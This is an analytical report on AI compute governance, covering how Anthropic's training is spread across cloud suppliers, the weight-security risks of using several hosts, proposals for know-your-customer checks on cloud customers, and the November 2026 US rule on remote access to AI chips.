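A run on Trainium would almost certainly stay with Amazon, which makes the chip and hosts it. A run on TPUs would stay with Google or whoever operates the leased TPUs. The provider is hardest to predict for a run on GPUs, because Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller providers all rent out Nvidia's chips, and moving code from one company's Nvidia cluster to another's takes much less work than moving it to a different type of chip.

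Reinforcement learning is easier to split across suppliers than pretraining. Many copies of the model attempt tasks, and a smaller group of chips uses the scored attempts to update the weights. The copies mostly send back text and only occasionally receive new weights, so they can work over slower links and run on a different family of chip from the one doing the updates. A developer short of machines could therefore run them wherever capacity is free. Anthropic could also save a half-trained model and continue with another supplier, provided it had already adapted the code. The claim that a run stays with one supplier is therefore strong for pretraining but much weaker for the stage after it, and this weakness matters more as developers put more compute into that later stage.

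### Research compute and serving compute

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. The $9.7 billion is probably mislabelled, because *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's whole compute bill for those six months at $8.9 billion. Zinner's figures give about the same total, with compute at 55 percent of $16.3 billion in revenue. The $9.7 billion is more likely to be all research spending, including salaries and other costs.

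Downing reports that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and less than a third to serving customers, so research took roughly twice as much.

Large training runs are only part of that research share, which also covers experiments, abandoned attempts and tests. The SpaceX contract gives a rough price for one run. Anthropic initially agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus 1 site. At that rate, 60,000 GPUs for three months, roughly what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, would cost about $1 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the fee also covered some capacity at a second site. A run of that size would therefore take perhaps a sixth of six months' research compute. A supplier that sees Anthropic spending heavily on research cannot tell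 from the bill alone how much of the spending went to one model.

### What each supplier could know about the largest run

Suppose Anthropic pretrains its next largest model on Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Heim and colleagues, Amazon could use its usage data to recognise the run and estimate its FLOP. But if Anthropic then moved the reinforcement learning to Google's TPUs, Amazon could no longer follow the model's training. Amazon also could not tell whether this was Anthropic's largest run, since that depends on what the other suppliers are hosting.

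In the same case, Google would see its TPUs doing other work. It might notice that Anthropic was not running a big pretraining job on them, but it could not tell whether Anthropic was running one elsewhere. If the run were on TPUs, the two companies' positions would be reversed. Even then, Google might see only part of the run, because Anthropic leases some of its capacity through Broadcom and other partners, and Google would have no usage records for TPUs in a building that another company operates.

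Microsoft's minimum payments began only in November 2026, so Microsoft probably did not host the pretraining of any Claude model released earlier that year. It could host the next one.

SpaceX may have supplied more of Anthropic's computing than its late arrival suggests. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute between July and September 2026, out of a total compute bill of $9.9 billion, and did not name the seller. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If the two figures describe the same machines, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to a supplier other than its "primary" one. SpaceX's prices were high, so its share of the computing was smaller than its share of the spending. Neither company has disclosed how much of that capacity, if any, was used for training.

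In the leased data centres, information that a single cloud provider would have is divided among several companies. The company that manages the building can measure its power draw, while the owner of the chips may know little more than that the rent is being paid. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips, and outside firms may not keep the detailed usage records that Amazon or Google would need to bill by the hour, so a training run there begins to resemble one on a developer's own machines.

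Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, Forlini notes. An order for capacity several years ahead shows a supplier how much Anthropic wants to buy, but not which model it is training.

Outsiders know even less, because public filings don't provide a full list of the hosts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the amended prospectus with everything Anthropic's partners filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. It counted eighteen relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which were named by both sides. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to "a private company". Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, a provider to which it has committed about $11.6 billion, and neither Anthropic's nor CoreWeave's filings mention the deal between them. Securities law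 requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so these gaps are not a sign of wrongdoing, but a regulator would have to ask Anthropic for the names. Anthropic's orchestration software decides where each job goes, so Anthropic is also probably the only party with a record of all its runs.

### More places to steal from

Every supplier that trains a model or uses it to answer requests must hold a complete copy of its weights, at least while the job lasts. When several suppliers share the work, a thief has to get into only one of them, and can choose the one with the weakest guards, network security or staff vetting.

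If, for illustration, each supplier had an independent 2 percent chance per year of letting someone copy the weights, using one supplier would mean a 2 percent risk and using six would mean about 11 percent. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because many thefts would go through Anthropic's own employees, passwords or software, and that risk stays much the same however many suppliers there are. But a supplier that has only just built its data centre may be easier to break into than Google, which could make the estimate too low. There isn't enough public evidence to compare Nscale's or Lambda's defences fairly with those of the big three.

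Having several suppliers makes the securer role that Heim and colleagues proposed harder to perform. Each supplier can protect only the copies of the model weights at its own site, so a strict rule for one achieves little if another protects the same weights less carefully. Anthropic also has to copy its weights more often. It said in May 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need a long time to remove such a large file. When it sends new weights between suppliers, it has to make exceptions to that limit and guard against their misuse.

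Anthropic can reduce the exposure without giving up its suppliers. It could use some of them only for experiments with small models and keep its most capable weights at a few well-defended sites. It could also rely on confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside its own protected memory, so the provider's staff cannot read them. This requires hardware support, and engineers would have to set it up and test it separately for each family of accelerator.

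Going back to one training supplier would remove fewer copies of Claude's weights than one might expect, because Anthropic sells Claude through all three major clouds. Selling through a cloud does not always mean running the model there, but a model on general sale probably sits with several companies wherever Anthropic trained it. The number of training suppliers matters most before release, when the weights need to exist only where Anthropic is training and testing the model. With a single host, there might be only one company to secure and question. If reinforcement learning runs on three companies' chips, there are three copies of an unreleased model to protect, and even the earliest safety tests on it may not have finished.

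## Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Anthropic's public filings do not give a full list of the companies that host its models, so a regulator would have to ask for one. Several proposals would instead require cloud providers to check who their customers are, keep records and report some customers to the government, much as banks do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

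*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the most detailed early plan. It starts from American banking law, which requires a bank to identify each customer and the people who own or control that customer, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The plan keeps most of these steps but applies them to very few customers.

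The checks begin at a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim would set at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Regulators would review the threshold regularly and lower it if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into FLOP, so they can tell when a customer is nearing the threshold. In practice they would often know sooner, since a developer that wants thousands of linked chips for tens of millions of dollars has to negotiate with a sales team. For customers whose use builds up gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and a cut-off for any that reach it without passing the checks.

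In 2023, it was reasonable to expect that most customers would fall either far below the threshold or well above it, which would make the warnings easy to act on. Some frontier models now take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so more customers probably fall in between.

For a customer above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members. It would also collect the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would check this information against government registries, ask what the computing power is for, and find out whether the customer is renting it to anyone else. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer that said it was running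 a finished model.

Most of these records would stay with the provider in case investigators needed them. The provider would report a customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile defined by officials. Egan and Heim's suggested grounds include a place on the Entity List (the foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence), close ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for much more compute than the current leading models typically need. A famous American lab could meet the last ground, since it doesn't depend on who the customer is.

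Egan and Heim contrast their scheme with US controls on chip exports, which were then a year old and did not cover renting. An exporter cannot recall a chip shipped to China or control its use, and the buyer can combine many chips into a large cluster, so the controls have to block even small sales. A rented chip supplies computing power only while the rental lasts, and the provider can allow small jobs, refuse large ones and end access at any time. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China to build its own capacity. They proposed instead to bar providers from supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List without a licence.

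A developer could avoid reporting rules by splitting its compute between accounts or providers. Some American bank customers did the same with their money when banks had to report transactions above $10,000, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. This would catch a developer that used its own name with two providers, but not one that used two shell companies, unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

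The other warning is that few banks complied with their reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, when US regulators did not enforce it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led more banks to comply.

### The US proposed rule of January 2024

The US government published its own version on January 29, 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and implemented two executive orders with different aims.

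President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. The order told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, and let it restrict service to customers or countries involved in such attacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on foreign customers that train large AI models, and extended identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The requirements still mainly targeted hacking, and the AI provision covered only models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity".

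Under the proposal, every American provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme. The provider would collect each prospective customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using documents or other methods, until it reasonably believed it knew who they were. If it could not, it could refuse, restrict or close the account. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed and certify its programme to the Commerce Department every year.

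BIS set no compute threshold for these checks, so they would apply even to a single rented server or a free trial. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", which included companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties. For a foreign reseller, the American provider supplying it would have to make sure that it ran an equivalent programme, send Commerce a copy within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix known failures. The law firm DWT pointed out that Commerce would have no direct means of enforcing the rule against the reseller, so enforcement would depend on the American company's willingness to drop a business partner. BIS also left out the foreign subsidiaries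 of American providers, after commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order.

The duty to report training bears most directly on frontier models. A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from a provider's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not escape the duty just by declining to ask why a customer wanted 6,000 linked accelerators. The duty would also apply if a customer began with another purpose and later switched to training a covered model. The report would have to include at least the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. BIS planned to define covered models in later notices, and until then the executive order's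 threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have applied.

BIS could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider had an approved programme for deterring abuse, but it would still have to file the training reports.

The "special measures" were the strongest power in the proposal. After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by people in a particular foreign country, or by a particular foreign person, if there were reasonable grounds to link them to malicious cyber activity. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, so a 90-day training run could finish before a measure took effect. Training a dangerous model would not justify a measure unless the developer had used American cloud services in cyberattacks.

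DWT reports that civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and that wilful violators risked up to 20 years in prison. For a large training contract, a fine of twice the contract's value would be substantial even for Amazon or Microsoft.

BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, but issued no final rule that year. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the reseller checks, but left his own 2021 order in place. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal. A year later, providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 reply in *Issues in Science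 and Technology* to an essay by Asad Ramzanali.

Congress has considered ordering the checks itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer's draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to require verification of foreign cloud customers. Its stated purpose is to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres, but its operative text does not require anyone to report a training run. The remote access rule that BIS (2026) issued in November uses export licences instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries, so operators will still have to find out who owns their customers.

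### The duties in California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have covered American customers too. It dealt mainly with the developers of the largest models, but one section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of machines with very fast network links and a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can perform one to two thousand trillion operations per second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so a cluster would need roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of them to meet the definition.

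The operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, which for a new model meant more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have to obtain the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have to validate this information and repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute again. It would also have to log the internet addresses from which the customer used the machines, keep its records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

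Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 60,000 H100s 90 days. At that rate, 40,000 H100s could do the same work in about four and a half months, but the bill's definition would have excluded a cluster of that size.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove as dangerous. This objection to the bill's threshold would apply equally to Egan and Heim's scheme.

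| Proposal | Customers covered | Where the duties begin | What the government would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | American and foreign | At about the compute used for the leading models of the day | Reports on customers that match a high-risk profile |
| BIS, 2024 | Foreign customers, and American ones with a foreign beneficial owner | Identity checks at any account; training reports for large models | Yearly certifications, and a report of each covered training run |
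| SB 1047, 2024 | American and foreign | At enough compute for a covered model, on a very large cluster | Records, if the attorney general asked for them |

### A well-known lab and an unknown firm

These rules are less useful when the customer is already well known. In 2022, when OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, Microsoft would have learned nothing new from OpenAI's proof of incorporation and list of directors. Neither would the government, since the two companies had announced their partnership in press releases. The government did not know whether OpenAI was training a new model, how large the model was, or when the run would finish.

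Officials need a report on the training itself, and the three proposals would have handled such reports very differently. The BIS rule would have produced no report, because OpenAI is an American company and its account would have been exempt. Commerce would have had a record of a French developer renting identical machines from Microsoft. Executive Order 14110 separately required American developers to report their own large runs, but that requirement ended with the order. SB 1047 would have made Microsoft assess whether OpenAI intended to train a covered model, but officials would have learned the answer only by asking. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, Microsoft would have had to report OpenAI if it requested far more compute than existing leading models had needed, so a run of ordinary frontier size might have gone unreported.

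Training reports are more useful when a lab has an exclusive contract with one cloud provider, because that provider's reports could cover every run. Identity checks, however strict, do not improve oversight of a well-known lab, because they only give the government a name it already has.

Suppose instead that a company founded six months ago in Singapore orders 6,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP, from a Malaysian reseller of an American cloud service. Without know-your-customer rules, the American provider can see the heavy chip use but may know only the reseller, which pays the bill.

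Under the BIS rule, the reseller would have had to ask who owned the Singaporean company, verify the answer and keep a record of it. If the run met the definition of a covered model, the reseller would have reported it to the provider, which would have reported it to Commerce. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would have fallen below the interim figure, so Commerce might have received no report of it, but investigators could still have found the owners' names. Egan and Heim's scheme would have the provider look into anyone renting its machines through a reseller, if the order crossed the threshold. SB 1047 was weakest on this point because the operator's customer was the reseller, and only the question about business purpose would have prompted the operator to look further.

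A determined customer could still hide who controls it. If five people each owned 20 percent, none would reach the 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners, and the provider would have to decide which of them exercised "substantial control", a phrase on which BIS was still inviting comments. A foreign group could also set up an American subsidiary under a manager living in California and hope the provider did not look beyond that manager. Even so, the customer would have to maintain a false identity through contract talks, payments and months of use, which would leave records for investigators that might not exist without any identity check.

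The case Issues cites shows the difference the threshold makes. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon's cloud to access Nvidia A100 and H100 chips that US export controls barred it from buying. Reuters, not Amazon, brought this to light, using Chinese procurement documents. It reported in August 2024 that the university paid about 200,000 yuan (some $28,000) through an intermediary. That buys at most around ten thousand hours on an H100, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 13 million. The BIS rule would have required someone to check the university's identity. Egan and Heim's scheme would have ignored the purchase, which they would accept because they did not think a small number of chips raised strategic concerns. Officials who want to stop all Chinese access need to check every account, but those looking for frontier training runs can skip those checks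 for nearly all customers.

### Cost and evasion

BIS estimated that its rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low figure assumes about 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which BIS thought the rule would not affect. BIS assumed that each customer check and each training report would take an employee 20 minutes.

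Industry thought BIS's cost estimate was far too low. Voci (2024), then a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that providers would have to set up entirely new compliance teams, as banks have done, and that small companies would suffer most. Banks' spending partly supports his argument. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, over 200 times BIS's highest figure. But banks spend that much mainly because they have to check millions of customers. A provider working to Egan and Heim's threshold would check only a few companies, each of which is spending tens of millions of dollars and already has most of the documents on hand for its own bank.

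Voci also doubted that the checks would catch anyone. He argued that hackers lie about their names or break into the accounts of real Americans, and that they quickly abandon the servers they have used. This argument is persuasive for hackers, who were the main target of the 2021 order, but much less so for training runs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs thousands of linked chips for months and would cost around $100 million at the prices Anthropic paid SpaceX, and a provider has weeks to check the customer before the machines are ready. A foreign government could probably maintain a convincing front company for that long, which is one reason Egan and Heim want officials to carry out their own spot checks.

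The Chamber wanted Commerce to split the proposal into one rule for hacking and another for AI. The suggestion was sound, whatever the Chamber's motive, because small providers that will never host a large training run had good reason to fight the identity checks, which were in the same rule as the training reports.

### Privacy and foreign customers

Critics of customer checks fear that they would let the government see into private computing. The Issues reply, which supports Ramzanali's call for KYC rules, argues that officials would see who the customers are but not the content of their work. The rules would formalise checks that some providers already make on large customers. Banks also report suspicious activity to federal authorities, and this is not generally considered surveillance of their customers' finances.

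The first part of that answer is right about names and addresses. The comparison with banks is shakier, because banks do monitor what their customers do with their money. The cloud proposals also cover more than identity. BIS wanted a log of the date and time of each access by a foreign customer, and Egan and Heim would treat large flows of data to or from a country of concern as a warning sign. Such records reveal little personal information when a corporation is training a model, but they could reveal a good deal about a foreign journalist or activist renting one small server. The BIS rule would have covered both.

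American privacy law also makes it legally risky for cloud providers to report suspicious customers. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, from Gottheimer's office, notes that companies generally may not disclose customer content or records to the government. Providers can verify customers voluntarily, and the larger ones probably already verify their biggest accounts, but they cannot safely report customers voluntarily. This is a strong reason to require reporting by law.

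Foreign customers may also distrust a provider that collects their details for the US government. Voci warned that European regulators already worry about American agencies' access to Europeans' data, and that new checks could endanger the agreement that lets companies transfer personal data across the Atlantic. European governments that favour local cloud companies would have a new argument for doing so, and Chinese providers could gain customers in poorer countries. He proposed limiting the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allied countries. That would reduce the friction, but a Chinese company trying to hide its origins would claim an address in an exempt country, and the provider would have no duty to check it.

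Egan and Heim also worry that the United States acting alone would push the customers who care most about privacy towards countries with looser rules. They propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fall short. Voci's letter points out that no such cooperation exists for cloud computing and that foreign providers generally do not verify identities. Building that cooperation would take years. In the meantime, the United States has some leverage because American companies design most of the advanced chips that foreign clouds need. Egan and Heim would threaten to withhold those chips if diplomacy failed.

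Whether customers would leave American cloud providers over the BIS rule depends on what they rent. A German hospital that disliked the rule could move its records to a European cloud, and many similar customers might. A developer that needs thousands of linked accelerators has far fewer options, and in 2023 American companies owned most of the data centres large enough for a big training run. That advantage is shrinking as companies such as Britain's Nscale build large sites, some of them in the United States. The BIS rule would still have applied to Nscale's American sites, because it covered American subsidiaries of foreign companies.

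## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips remotely

Governments can use customer checks to learn who is renting computing power, and export controls to forbid supplying it. For years, American export controls covered the sale of AI chips but generally not renting time on them. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended the controls to renting. It targets Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres and has little effect on American developers.

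### How a barred buyer could become a customer

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. In November 2023, BIS extended the requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell the same chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. After BIS stopped enforcing a later measure, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, exporters became unsure whether the requirement still covered these subsidiaries. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

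In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts the history. BIS treated an export as a transfer of hardware, software or technology, and a customer who sends jobs to a distant machine need not receive any of these. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing that could not have bought them itself. Even the May guidance from BIS (2026) assured bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop what they were already doing.

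The renter gets most of what a buyer would, since it can download the finished model's weights and keep them after the lease ends. The provider could still cut the renter off during the lease, as Egan and Heim had stressed, but a Malaysian company with a paying customer had no reason to.

Nvidia had itself begun to limit the business. A week before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners had to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. The quota limits the Chinese share but not the amount, and 49 percent of a site with 100,000 chips is still enough for a large training run.

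### Two bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for BIS's powers, to let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips much as it controls shipping them. Wiley Rein describes renting as outside the controls until the BIS rule, which implies that the bill had not changed the law by November.

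The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, relies on cloud providers to report suspicious customers voluntarily. It was apparently also still before Congress at the start of December. The bill would not force unwilling providers to report, but it matters for those that want to report and worry about privacy law.

BIS issued the rule without waiting for either bill. It used the existing 2018 Act and skipped the usual notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS avoided needing new powers over services by applying the licence requirement to the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a chip will go into a data centre that rents to restricted customers. If the data centre later starts renting to such customers, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chip, which also needs a licence.

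### Which data centres need a licence

The central clause is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it applies to data centres "wherever located" that give a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. The clause depends on where the customer comes from, so a data centre in Norway or Japan would need a licence on the same terms as one in Malaysia. Johnson's report instead places the data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

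The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries, including China, that are under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies headquartered elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese developer counts as Chinese. A company that really moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, and had no Chinese parent, would seem to fall outside the test even if all its engineers stayed in Beijing. BIS expects data centres and chip sellers to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, which might reveal such a case, but the licence requirement depends on the headquarters.

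The clause covers indirect as well as direct access, so it also applies when a customer rents through a reseller. For it to apply to a sale of chips, the seller must have "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the sale. In export law, as in the 2024 proposal on customer checks, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use. If the data centre starts serving a Chinese customer after the sale, the duty passes to its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even for someone who had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so the clause still covers Nvidia chips built into a Taiwanese server.

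Because BIS reviews applications case by case, an official could ask a Chinese developer what it planned to train and refuse the licence if the answer was unsatisfactory, but doing so would be discretionary.

One exemption does depend on what the chips do. No one needs a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social networks show their users. BIS considers them harmless. They run on the same accelerators as language models, and some Chinese internet companies build both. Such a company has a reason to claim that all its chips are for recommendations, and its provider would have to decide whether to believe it, which is hard with only billing records. Power use and network traffic might help, though large recommenders also need training, which may look similar.

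### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 15,800, and around 760 of them reach the threshold. They would fill 95 servers and draw just under a megawatt before cooling. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 330 are enough. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both have a TPP below 21,000, so a data centre would need more than 570 of either to reach the threshold.

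At full speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2×10²⁴ FLOP in a 30-day month. Real training runs are much slower, because chips wait for data and for each other. Heim and colleagues' estimate for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP implies about a fifth of full speed. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold would perform about 4×10²³ FLOP a month and would take the following times to complete these runs.

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time on 760 H100s |
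|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10²³ | About three weeks |
| A run at the threshold Anthropic now recommends | 10²⁵ | About two years |
| A run at the threshold of the revoked Biden order | 10²⁶ | About 20 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10²⁶ | Almost a century |

Anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model in a few months will be far above the threshold. Many customers who aren't training frontier models will also exceed it, such as a Chinese carmaker that rents a thousand H100s in Germany to develop its driving software. The threshold may be this low because BIS set out to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. It is still far above the Shenzhen University purchase that Reuters uncovered in 2024. Capacity at the threshold would supply all the hours the university bought in less than a day.

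TPP measures speed, and the threshold does not account for how long a customer uses the chips. A customer could use 750 H100s for two years and do almost 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone needing a licence, while renting 800 for a week would apparently require one. This is a strange result for a regulator interested in training runs, since total compute is what matters for the model. Egan and Heim's scheme used total compute. However, a provider can apply a speed limit on the day it signs the contract, without knowing how long the customer will stay.

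A developer might also try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work across data centres. BIS partly anticipated this. According to Morrison Foerster, operators must add up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The 6,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP could still be divided among eight unlinked sites with 750 each. Pretraining across eight sites would be slow and awkward, and the connections it required might make them linked data centres. Reinforcement learning is easier to split up, so it is better suited to evading the rule. A developer could place copies of the model with eight unrelated companies without any of them knowing about the others.

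It is also unclear whether an operator must count several small Chinese customers together. BIS's preamble refers to access for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster's summary uses "companies". The firm considers the threshold and the aggregation method key points for industry to raise with BIS, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating capacity for Chinese customers from the rest.

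### The five added countries

A second clause requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere too high. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials had suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totalled $12 billion.

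Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, as long as someone reports the shipments. Stan says the American companies must file monthly reports. Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, which seems the better reading because the export regulations mostly bind the person moving the goods. Either way, the reports cover the movement of chips, and a shipper cannot know which jobs will run on them.

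The exemption applies only to the five-country clause. An American cloud company that runs a data centre in Malaysia can import chips without a licence, but it will need a licence to rent a thousand H100s there to a Chinese developer.

A Chinese company that wants to rent large numbers of chips may now need a licence. BIS also made two other changes. It tightened the checks that foreign chip factories and packaging companies must carry out on designers from countries that face a licence requirement, to stop Chinese companies from simply having their own advanced chips made abroad. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights.

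### When the clauses take effect

BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on publication three days later. Shipments already on their way had until December 21, under certain conditions. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese developer could therefore still be training on an existing cluster in Malaysia in early December while its provider waited for an answer from BIS. A 90-day run that started on the day of publication would finish at about the deadline.

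### Three customers

Suppose a developer based in Beijing wants to rent 6,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days. That is about eight times the threshold, so the data centre needs a licence for this customer. If a Malaysian company has yet to buy the chips, their seller also needs a licence to ship them to Malaysia. Both requirements apply whether the developer is training a frontier model, simulating the weather or running a chatbot. The provider has to know where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how many chips the customer has, but nobody has to count FLOP.

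Suppose an American lab leases an entire site in Brazil from a local developer. The clause on remote access does not apply, because the lab is not headquartered in an embargoed country. The five-country clause does cover Brazil, but the exemption for American companies should remove the need for a licence if the lab is the end user of the chips. Under a contract where the Brazilian company buys the chips and rents them out, that company might count as the end user, and its supplier would then need a licence. BIS would learn from the reports, at most, that chips had gone to Brazil for an American lab. The lab could use them for a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's without telling anyone.

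The rule does not cover an American lab that rents everything from one American cloud, in data centres in Virginia and Texas. The licence duty applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a chip from Texas to Virginia is none of these. Microsoft would have had nothing to apply for or report while it was OpenAI's exclusive provider. A Chinese customer renting in Virginia seems to be outside the clause for the same reason, which is odd for a rule about Chinese access to American chips. The stalled 2024 proposal would have covered that customer, as would Gottheimer's draft bill.

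An exclusive contract therefore matters only for the Beijing developer. If it has a single provider, its use is certain to exceed the threshold, but if it spreads that use across many small providers, it might not. BIS learns the same amount about American labs, which have trained most of the frontier models, however many providers they use.

### Early criticism and the problem of enforcement

One early complaint was that BIS had not written the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan's report. The authorship matters because BIS staff must now interpret the threshold, judge the licence applications and investigate data centres on several continents.

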